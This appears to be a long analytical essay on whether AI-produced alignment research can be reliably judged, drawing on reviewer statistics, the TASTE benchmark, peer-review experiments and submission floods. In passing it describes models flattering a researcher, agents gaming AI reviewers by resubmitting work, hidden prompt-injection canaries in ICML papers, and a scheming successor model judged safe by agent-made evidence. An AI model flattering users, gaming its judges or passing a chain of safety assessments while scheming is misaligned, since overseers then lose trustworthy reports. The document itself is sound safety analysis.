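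The overall safety assessment is the least like mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks that even an assessment for an automated researcher would be partly conceptual. But Africa reports that Carlsmith also thinks people could verify a safety argument reasonably well if it rested on independent lines of evidence. If he is right, developers could make a lot of progress by collecting plenty of well-checked evidence, and strategic judgement would matter less. Otherwise, category D remains a bottleneck however easy the other three become.

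The evidence so far supports the first step of Carlsmith's plan, since AI labour has achieved the most where results were easy to check. There is some hope for the second step too, because in mathematics AI now helps people check proofs as well as write them. But mathematicians already had Lean and a large, carefully reviewed library of definitions. Alignment researchers have no comparable tools for judging an argument about whether a powerful model is safe, and it is still unclear whether more experiments would provide them.

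## Can people or models recognise the rare valuable result?

Suppose one alignment paper in 1,000 matters, and a seemingly good reviewer recommends 80% of the papers that matter and only 10% of the rest. Out of 100,000 papers, the reviewer would recommend 80 of the 100 that matter and 9,990 of the others, so under 1% of the shortlist would matter.

In general, let p be the share of papers that matter, s the share of those that the reviewer recommends, and f the share of the rest that the reviewer recommends by mistake. The share of the shortlist that matters is then:

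ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When important papers are this rare, the share of recommended papers that are important depends mostly on how often the reviewer wrongly recommends the others. A reviewer who caught every important paper would raise that share only from 0.8% to 1%. A reviewer who instead cut wrong recommendations from 10% of the other papers to 1% would raise it to about 7%.

The original shortlist already saves a lot of work, because someone would have to read about 126 of its papers to find one that matters, compared with 1,000 from the full pile. More reviewers with the same error rates could shorten it further. A second would leave 64 important papers and 999 others, and a third reviewer would leave about 51 and 100. About one in three papers on the final list would matter, but the reviewers would have rejected nearly half of the important papers.

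Adding a second reviewer works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second also recommends half of the bad papers that the first recommended, about 5,000 bad papers remain on the list, and only 1.3% of the listed papers are valuable.

### How good does a judge have to be?

Papers vary in value by degree, so a more realistic measure of a reviewer is judge validity, r, the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the real value of the research. A reviewer with an r of 1 ranks every paper correctly, and one with an r of 0 does no better than picking at random.

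If quality and scores both follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, each extra point of score predicts r extra points of quality. The top-scored of n papers has an average score of m(n), the expected maximum of n draws, so its expected quality is:

r × m(n)

If a judge's ratings correlate with true quality at r = 0.6, the paper they rate highest out of 100 has an expected quality of 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. A judge with an r of 0.3 who picks from 1,000 papers gets only 0.97, and would need about two million papers to match the first judge.

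A single number can't fully describe how well a reviewer judges papers, though. A reviewer might rank ordinary papers well but reject the strange one that turns out to be a breakthrough. If quality has a heavy tail, that one mistake could lose more value than all the reviewer's other mistakes combined.

### Anthropic's test of research taste

Nobody can measure r directly for most alignment research, because nobody knows what the research is worth. The closest substitute is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic published in August, tests whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers.

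The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. One was how to anticipate attacks from a scheming model that targets weaknesses nobody has tested. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 of the questions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the new proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

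Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement between pairs was no higher overall, at 49%. But when a researcher held a preference with strong confidence after the discussion, the researchers in the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. These preferences made up less than a fifth of the total, and agreement on the rest was no better than chance. Discussion may mainly have helped researchers notice which of their own opinions deserved confidence.

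The researchers probably disagreed partly because they were rushed. They had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, a problem that more time could fix. More careful reading wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

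For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people do, they compared that researcher's preference in each pair with scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with them. These agreed 77% of the time, rising to 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

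Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, with 60%. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance. Luck could explain even the top score. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses typically scores about five points away from 50%, and Baig and colleagues' chart covers 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Pure luck is less likely, though, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it put more effort into each answer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score one proposal at a time.

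Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, despite instructions not to, especially in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same test, it got only about four of the 18 right, compared with about nine expected from guessing.

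Some models did better when they saw examples of the researchers' preferences. Kimi K3 scored 59% with only the scoring instructions and 66% with examples added. But the models' written justifications often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. A model can learn to predict a reviewer's opinion this way without getting better at recognising good research.

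### From accuracy to validity

A simple formula connects these percentages with r. If quality and scores are normally distributed, a judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If proposal quality and judges' scores are normally distributed, a judge who picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time gives scores that have a correlation of about 0.31 with true quality. At 77% accuracy, the correlation is about 0.75. If each judge chose the best-looking of 100 proposals, the expected quality of the choice would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average for the more accurate judge and about 0.8 for the less accurate one. The less accurate judge would need roughly a billion proposals to do as well.

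These figures are only illustrative. Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, so the remaining pairs are easier to judge than random ones, and the true values of r are probably lower. On the unfiltered pairs, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between two researchers' scores.

The labels are also the researchers' opinions, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat the researchers' mistakes, and a model with better judgement could score lower. TASTE tests proposals rather than finished research. Someone who reads a paper can see how the experiment turned out, which should make good work easier to recognise. And since a single model wrote all the proposals, there may have been no exceptional one to find.

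### How often do human reviewers agree?

In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tested its reviewing by giving some papers to two separate groups of reviewers. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) reports that if the conference had repeated its review, it would have accepted only 43% of the same papers again. In a similar experiment in 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, according to *APRES* (2026).

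The 2021 figure understates how much the committees disagreed about which papers to accept, because it includes many weak papers that committees can easily agree to reject. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23. Then about 11 or 12 of each committee's 25 acceptances, nearly half, are papers that the other rejected.

With normally distributed scores, this much disagreement implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two committees. If quality is the only thing that makes them agree, each committee's r is the square root of that, or about 0.77. If they also share preferences unrelated to quality, such as a liking for fashionable topics, r is lower. These values are for a whole committee, so a single reviewer's r would usually be lower.

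*Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* also simulated repeat reviews for another large conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2020. An accepted paper had a 59% chance of being accepted again if it was on computer vision and 68% if it was on theory. This suggests that reviewers don't always find theory harder to judge, at least when it comes with proofs. Adding reviewers barely reduced the randomness.

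### What AI reviewers can do

If agents produce thousands of papers a day, only other AI systems will be able to read them all. There is good evidence that AI systems can write useful reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons.

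But a review can give an author twenty sound criticisms without scoring the paper accurately. Someone facing 10,000 papers needs accurate scores to choose which ten to read.

AI reviewers score the same paper fairly consistently. In October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

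Voss treats even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper as a basic failure. That seems too harsh, because a reviewer who gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would meet the standard of ten identical scores in a row for little more than half of the papers. *APRES* found AI committees more consistent than human ones.

However, consistency alone doesn't make a judge's scores valid. A reviewer who scored papers by page count would give the same scores every time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) gives the same warning about a model that was more consistent than people at judging which parts of a paper contributed most.

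Inconsistency limits a judge's validity, since the correlation between its scores and quality can't exceed the square root of the correlation between its repeated scores. But a judge may fall far below that limit. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, rate papers from their abstracts. The model's ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.65 for a single rating, but even the average of three ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the study's measure of quality.

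Newer models also give the same papers different ratings. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Three rated nearly every paper a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku did so for only 7%. Two of the six were still consistent with themselves, changing their rating on a second review only 5% or 6% of the time.

Differences in reviewers' strictness needn't matter, because whoever runs the filter can move the cut-off. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) recommends checking the threshold and controlling which version of a model does the reviewing. But the six reviewers also ranked the papers differently, which is a bigger problem. The correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. If the two that agreed least were equally good judges with independent errors, each one's correlation with the papers' true quality (r) would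 be only about 0.4.

### Eight reviewers with the same blind spots

Averaging several judges' scores normally cancels out some of their errors. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested this with up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. One model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did. But eight models together judged papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Together, the eight models missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

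Suppose a single reviewer has an r of 0.5. The average of eight such reviewers would have an r of about 0.85 if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would reach only about 0.61, and adding more reviewers could not raise it much above 0.63. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

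Mueller's results are still much better than those on TASTE, where most models were near chance. Finished papers contain more information than proposals, and they vary more in quality than proposals from a single model. Models may also benefit from remembering the papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that recent models can identify who wrote papers with known decisions from the titles alone, so tests on old papers may overstate how well models would judge new alignment research, which they can't have memorised.

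A filter also has to catch persuasive errors. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, took 200 articles from leading journals and planted one serious methodological or statistical flaw in each. Four models each found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. At that rate, even the best model would miss the flaws in about 20 of 50 such papers.

The same models had recommended major revision or rejection in about three-quarters of their reviews of the original articles. Some of this criticism may have been fair, since leading journals publish flawed work. But the models differed widely. One demanded major changes to 17.5% of the articles, while another demanded them for every article, so its recommendations could not help anyone choose what to read.

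### When the highest score is a bad sign

The top score in a large pile of papers is usually partly luck, as with the agents' best methods. If scoring errors are normally distributed, choosing the top scorer from a larger pile still gets you a better paper on average.

Picking the paper the judge rates highest can fail if a few papers contain something that fools the judge completely. Suppose thousands of agents try to train a lie detector, and most of their detectors are right about 80% of the time. One agent reports 99%. It may have had a brilliant idea, or it may have let test questions slip into the training data. As the number of reports grows, so does the chance that at least one contains this mistake, and that report will go to the top of the list.

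The table below assumes a judge with an r of 0.6. In the last column, one paper in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it the top score, and these papers are otherwise of average quality (zero).

| Number of papers | Expected quality of the winner, no misleading flaws | Expected quality of the winner, one misleading flaw per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 0.72 |
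| 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

When flaws can mislead the judge, going from 100 papers to 10,000 makes the selected paper worse. At 10,000, at least one paper will almost certainly fool the judge, so the search does no better than picking a paper at random.

Only about ten of the 10,000 papers would have the flaw, so a person who carefully checked the top twenty could throw those out and still find an excellent paper. But the second check has to detect what the first one missed, and another AI reviewer with the same blind spot would approve all ten flawed papers.

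The flaws may also come from attempts to raise a paper's review scores. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly increase its scores from AI reviewers. If agents can see a judge's scores and try again, as Arcadia Impact's agents did when they resubmitted the same blog post, they may find such tricks without being told to. Misleading papers would then be much more common than one in 1,000.

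### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike's plan for automating alignment assumed that evaluating research is usually easier than producing it. That is clearly true of some research. An agent might try 10,000 prompts before it finds one that makes a model sabotage code, but anyone can then test that prompt in a minute.

In TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and experienced researchers mostly couldn't agree on which were better. This counts against the assumption that any competent researcher can sort agents' ideas quickly. Researchers might still recognise an outstanding proposal, since it's often hard to rank two middling ideas but easy to see that a third is much better than both.

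The alignment researcher John Wentworth debated this with Carlsmith in online comments. Carlsmith argued that people only need to be able to test an AI system's new conceptual claims, even if they could never have come up with them on their own. Developers could then reward the system for claims that pass.

Wentworth accepted that this might work for a highly capable system if all the important progress can be checked, but he doubted that it would work for agents of roughly human ability with a realistic amount of training. He also pointed out that when an AI system names a key idea missing from a paper, you can usually check whether it's right, but when it reports that the paper looks fine, you can't check that nothing is missing. He had already run into this with language models that flattered him and failed to mention a basic confusion in his work.

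Another participant suggested a lower standard, in which an AI system might only need to mention the problems it knows about, or be not much worse than human researchers at finding them. Wentworth objected that this still relies on an assumption nobody can verify. Experiments like Hamroun's partly address this objection, because people can plant flaws and count how many a reviewer finds. But they can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, and Wentworth worries most about missing ideas that nobody has thought of.

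Carlsmith replied that, unless the AI system is deliberately holding back, other fields have much the same problem. A company that asks for a better model architecture can test the one it gets, but can't be sure the system didn't overlook a better one. Wentworth roughly agreed, and expected commercial pressure to make AI better at conceptual work. But he thought the methods that eventually succeed might be very different from today's, which would bring new surprises.

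Carlsmith's comparison applies well to a team looking for a method, because the method the team finds still works even if it overlooks a better one. The comparison applies less well to a safety assessment, which depends partly on the claim that nobody has overlooked anything important.

It is also hard to know whose judgement to trust. One commenter in the same exchange said that in ordinary science, a few people with good judgement work out the answer early from hints and indirect evidence, then collect more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Where no such evidence is available, people with poor judgement never have to admit they were wrong, and they can rise to senior positions and hire others like themselves. So even if somebody recognises the one valuable paper in a thousand, the rest of the field may be unable to tell that person from the many others who are equally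 confident about other papers.

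## Does volume overwhelm reviewers and crowd out good work?

Machine-learning venues receive far more papers than they did two years ago, and some of the extra papers are AI-written and can't be explained by their own authors. Most of the best papers still seem to get accepted. But reviewers now spend more of their time on weak papers, which may mainly hurt good researchers who aren't well known.

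### An interpretability workshop with 801 submissions

The closest evidence for alignment research comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting for researchers who study how AI models work internally. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 workshops were only seven months apart.

The workshop's programme chairs, all specialists in the subject, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts. Often they still couldn't tell what an abstract claimed after reading it three times. To find the worst cases, they ran every abstract through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and checked every bibliography for invented references. One of the chairs then read each paper that either check had flagged. They rejected 59 papers, which left 742 for the reviewers. Many reviewers still complained about reviewing low-effort AI-generated work.

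Who submits papers has changed too. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, which accounts for more than a quarter of the growth. Papers whose first author was also first author on at least one other submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers looked more AI-written than average. This would fit with agents letting one person do the work of a team, although newcomers without collaborators would also produce more single-author papers.

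The workshop would have grown even without AI. Interpretability is a young and popular subject, and submissions to the large machine-learning conferences have been growing roughly exponentially for years. The organisers of one of those conferences, ICLR, say that much of the growth in machine-learning papers came before AI could play a substantial part in research. The workshop's chairs did not try to work out how much of their increase came from AI tools, so the workshop shows what reviewing is like during a flood of submissions but not how much AI contributed to it.

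### Did the best papers still get through?

The chairs divided each paper into chunks and counted how many Pangram flagged as AI-written. They chose the best papers as spotlights, and over 90% of these had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Other accepted papers had more flagged text, and rejected papers had the most. Heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted.

This is fairly good news, because it suggests reviewers could still separate most of the slop from the best work. But the chairs partly created the pattern themselves by using Pangram to choose which abstracts to examine for early rejection, so the papers they rejected at that stage were bound to contain a lot of flagged text. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot, whatever the quality of the research. And nobody knows how many excellent papers the reviewers missed.

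Pangram also measures only the style of the writing. A careful researcher who asks a chatbot to tidy up the English may get a high score, while someone who has an agent do all the research but writes the paper personally will get a low one. Some of the spotlight papers could therefore have relied heavily on agents. The workshop's figures are evidence against papers written by AI, not against research done by AI.

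The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tested more directly whether authors understood their papers. In September 2026, TMLR described how one of its editors-in-chief had picked ten submissions headed for early rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The sample is tiny, and the editor chose the papers because they already looked bad, but this is better evidence than a style detector can provide. One of the journal's editors also reported that single-author submissions had risen 13-fold in a year.

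The workshop's reviews have changed as much as its papers. In 2024, almost every review looked human-written. By 2026, half of the reviews had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% had every chunk flagged. Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews that looked AI-written and 3.08 from reviews that looked human-written. Of these papers, 24 had at least one review of each kind, and the reviews that looked AI-written scored them 1.38 points higher on average.

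AI reviewers may be generous to all papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two accepted about two-thirds. If AI-written reviews raise every paper's score by the same amount, the main harm is that a paper's score depends partly on whether it happens to get one. If they favour AI-written papers, peer review is weakest at filtering the papers it most needs to catch. We can't tell which is true from the 24 papers, because all of them were AI-written.

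### Are there enough reviewers?

The large conferences have grown more slowly than the workshop, but they started from a much larger base.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 1.7 times in one year |
| AAAI | about half as many (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | 2 times in one year |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times in three years |
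| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |

The last row comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The ICML figures come from a study of reviewing at ICML, and the study also counted 17,886 reviewers in 2026.

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many people a conference can recruit. At AAAI, according to Verma, the committee that oversees reviewing tripled to 28,000 members while submissions only doubled. ICLR's 2026 fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, up 18% from 18,325 the year before, but papers rose 68%. If every paper needs four reviews, the average load rose from about 2.5 reviews per person to 3.6. But the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, nearly doubled, so each had slightly fewer papers than in 2025.

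These averages leave out some of the extra work. ICLR (2026) found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist. It built a system to detect them, which often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore looked at every flagged paper before the conference rejected it. The organisers also had more than 75,000 reviews to supervise, too many to check consistently by hand, so they ran two AI-text detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written.

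Recruiting more reviewers also doesn't guarantee more expertise. As ICLR points out, people early in their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design or know whether a finding is new. A field of constant size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers, but a field with many more newcomers than experts may not. Experienced people are hard to recruit. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to review 477 workshop proposals, and only 353 agreed.

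The next ICLR will be a much harder test. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to the 2027 conference at about 60,000 and shared another researcher's post saying this was more than in all previous years combined. The figure is unofficial and may include papers that ICLR would leave out of its final count. But if the figure is roughly right and each paper gets four reviews, the conference will need about 57,000 reviewers, each writing as many reviews as the 18,054 reviewers in 2026 did on average. Before those submissions arrived, ICLR had already told authors that growth "has begun to strain the review system".

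### ICML's experiment with AI-assisted reviewing

Reviewers could cope with more papers if AI made them faster without making their decisions worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which ICML tested part of this in 2026.

The conference had two sets of rules for how reviewers could use language models. Under the permissive rules, reviewers could use one to understand a paper, read up on related work and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Under the conservative rules, they could not use one. Authors accepted the permissive rules for 16,877 papers, and the organisers then randomly moved a tenth of those papers to the conservative rules.

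The rules made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the conservative rules and 26.5% under the permissive ones, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive rules were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them very slightly better, but length alone may explain about half of the difference in ratings.

Permissive papers could still have some reviewers who had to follow the conservative rules, which would make the comparison less clear. So the organisers also took about 1,900 reviewers who were happy with either set of rules and randomly assigned them to one or the other. This gave them 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, and the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average.

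But many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rules admitted doing something explicitly forbidden, such as asking the model to identify a paper's weaknesses. They often cited heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. ICML had also hidden instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert two telltale phrases into a review. This method caught only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

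The experiment therefore compared reviewers who used AI somewhat more with reviewers who used it somewhat less. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rules, a gap of 13 percentage points. If AI involvement added 1.38 points to a review's score, as it did in the workshop's 24 papers, this gap would have raised the permissive group's average by about 0.18. The experiment should have detected that, since its margin of error was about 0.07. But if AI involvement added only half a point, the experiment could easily have missed the effect.

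This makes it unlikely that AI-assisted reviews inflate scores across the board by as much as they seemed to at the workshop. The two results are still compatible, because the 1.38 points applied only to papers that were heavily AI-written, and ICML's reviewers mostly used AI to understand papers and polish text. Kim and colleagues also mention research showing that detectors often label human reviews as AI-written after a model has polished them. Pangram may not distinguish a reviewer who asks a chatbot to tidy up notes from one who has it write the whole review, although only the second has stopped judging the paper.

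Among ICML reviewers who used language models, 76% thought they had saved time and 76% thought their reviews had improved. These are self-assessments, and Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the reviews were more accurate. AI may well have let each reviewer handle more papers, but nobody has shown that reviewers could do so without reviewing some of them poorly.

More papers may make reviewing worse, but human reviewers already weren't very good at catching errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a submission, and only one of 79 human reviews found it.

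### The same hundred hours for ten times as many papers

Volume could hurt even if none of the extra papers are bad. If reviewers have 100 hours to find the best paper in a pile, they can spend two hours on each of 50 papers but only 12 minutes on each of 500. Less reading time should make their scores a worse guide to quality. Suppose their judge validity, r, falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

On the same bell curve as before, the best of 50 papers scores 2.25 on average and the best of 500 scores 3.04. Multiplying by r gives the expected quality of the paper that the reviewers choose:

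0.6 × 2.25 = 1.35

0.2 × 3.04 = 0.61

Reviewers pick a worse paper from the larger pile than from the smaller one, even though the larger pile's best paper is better. The drop in r is an assumption, but a plausible one. When Anthropic gave researchers six minutes to judge each proposal in TASTE, the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The reviewers don't have to divide their time equally, though. If they picked 50 of the 500 papers at random, spent two hours on each and ignored the rest, the expected quality of the chosen paper would return to 1.35. If they instead skimmed all 500 for six minutes each and spent the other 50 hours on the 25 most promising, it would be about 1.5, even if the skim had an r of only 0.15. On these assumptions, the flood helps slightly, provided the reviewers are willing to reject 475 papers after a six-minute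 skim.

Conferences generally aren't free to skim submissions, because they promise each author a proper review. An author who had waited months would be angry to learn that the review took six minutes. A research team looking for ideas has made no such promise and can skim as quickly as it likes. A flood of mediocre papers could therefore be much worse for peer review than for the researchers who read them.

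The random sample also works only if the new papers are as good as the old ones. Suppose the original 50 papers remain, but the other 450 are worse by one standard deviation on average. A random 50 would then contain about five of the originals. If reviewers spent two hours reading each paper in the sample, the expected quality of the one they chose would fall to about 0.6. They would do much better if they could recognise the original 50 before reading them.

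### When good writing stops being a clue

Clear, sophisticated writing used to give readers some evidence of careful research, because it took effort, and people who wrote carefully had often run their experiments carefully too. A language model can now produce such writing in seconds, so it is weaker evidence than it was.

In their 2025 paper *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied a large collection of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They found that scientists who started using language models to write then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. More complex prose tended to go with better research in papers written without AI, but with worse research in AI-assisted papers.

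In the example of the 500 papers, a reviewer with 12 minutes has to rely on surface features. If those features become misleading, skimming becomes less reliable even if reviewers have as much time as before. Reviewers may adapt by treating chatbot-like prose as a bad sign, which would have been a reasonable guide at the workshop. But this penalises researchers who need help with their English, and it will stop working once authors learn to disguise the style.

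Kusumegi and colleagues also found that scientists who used language models cited more varied work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. AI search tools could bring good research to people who would otherwise miss it, which might offset some of the damage from extra volume.

In another large study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged less with each other's work. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

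Most of the AI in that study was machine learning used to analyse data, not agents that write papers. The scientists who adopted it may also have already been more productive. Still, the result fits the behaviour of Anthropic's agents, which settled on a few families of methods even when they had many to choose from. Alignment has well-developed benchmarks for sycophancy and jailbreaks, but almost nothing comparable for deciding whether a powerful model is hiding its goals. If agents mostly work on problems they can measure, they could fill the field's journals and conferences with papers on problems like sycophancy and jailbreaks, and researchers studying problems like hidden goals might find it harder to get anyone to read their work.

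### What happens to attention in very large fields

Even if conferences found enough reviewers, good papers could still go unread. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans argued that this happens when a field gets too big. They studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that in years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous.

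In electrical engineering, for example, when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of all citations and the least-cited half received about 44%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half a little over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers fall back on the well-known ones, and tend to see each new paper as a variation on them instead of asking whether it offers something different. They also suggest that when many new ideas arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread from one group of researchers to the next. A good paper in a huge field has to become popular almost immediately or it disappears, whereas in a small field it can gain readers gradually over several years.

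The evidence for this has weaknesses. Fields usually grow as they get older, and an older field may have a settled list of famous papers because it has already found its best ideas. People also cite well-known papers out of habit, so citations may be a poor guide to what they read. Chu and Evans relied partly on a measure of how far a new paper displaces the work it builds on. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues showed that this measure falls as reference lists get longer, even if the research is just as original. This weakens the claim that large fields produce fewer disruptive papers, but it does much less damage to the finding that citations become more concentrated.

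Alignment is far smaller than the fields where Chu and Evans saw the strongest effects, but agents could quickly make it that large. At four papers every half hour, the automated assistant Liz Lemma would produce about 70,000 papers a year, which is well within the range of electrical engineering's annual output. Whether those papers had the same effect would depend on whether researchers treated them as part of the field's literature or ignored them.

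The effect would be worse for alignment than for most subjects if alignment researchers are still missing something basic, as John Wentworth fears. A stable list of famous papers does little harm in a field that already has the right foundations. But a paper that supplies a missing foundation may well look odd and cite few of the famous ones, and it would probably need years of discussion to catch on.

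### Readers who already ignore most papers

The obvious reply to the worry about crowding out is that nobody reads most papers now. A researcher typically follows a few dozen people and a handful of laboratories, and reads whatever colleagues recommend. Adding 70,000 papers that none of those people mention wouldn't change what the researcher reads.

This is probably right about established researchers, and it explains how a flood can be a nuisance for reviewers, who have to deal with whatever arrives, but barely matter to readers, who can choose what to read. In the earlier example, someone who trusts a network can pick out the original 50 papers by the names on them, spend two hours on each and get back to 1.35.

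Good but unknown researchers lose out. ICLR has some data on a similar group. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these papers without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Many of these papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but many others were excellent. ICLR expected the share of submissions with no author on the committee to be much higher for 2027.

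Those proportions imply that roughly 450 of the 5,355 papers ICLR accepted came from this group. The estimate is rough, partly because ICLR's figures don't quite match. A quarter of that 20% would be nearly 1,000 papers, but the official total for early rejections is 779. Some of the authors were also probably well known despite not being on the committee. Even so, a reader who skipped the group to save time would have missed several hundred papers that reviewers thought were good enough to publish.

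Peer review has been one of the main ways for unknown researchers to get noticed, since reviewers at these conferences don't see the authors' names. If reviewing gets less reliable, good papers by unknown authors become harder to distinguish from mediocre ones, and readers have more reason to rely on names. Promising newcomers may then give up or join a famous group, which makes unknown authors easier to ignore because names become a better guide to quality. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening in alignment research.

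Agents are unknown authors too. If readers protect themselves by ignoring anything without a trusted name on it, a flood of automated research does them little harm, but they also miss the rare excellent result that was supposed to justify the flood. An agent's work would get attention only if someone with a reputation vouched for it. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts had OpenAI's reputation behind them, and people started finding mistakes in them within a day. If an anonymous account had posted the same files, even the correct ones might have sat unread for months.

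## Can a large body of research make an unsafe system look safe?

Researchers can skip an anonymous paper, but a company about to release a model has to rely on its own evidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if agents produce most of this evidence, it could convince everyone involved that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This is a prediction, and they give no example from a real release. But part of their argument is about probability, and a short calculation shows how large the mistake could be.

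### A chain of safety assessments

The plan they criticise works in generations. Developers start with an agent they have good reason to trust. Many copies of it work with human researchers to align its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, which here is an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the successor, and it helps assess the next agent. People do a smaller share of the work each time. The hope is that each agent only has to help align one slightly more capable than itself.

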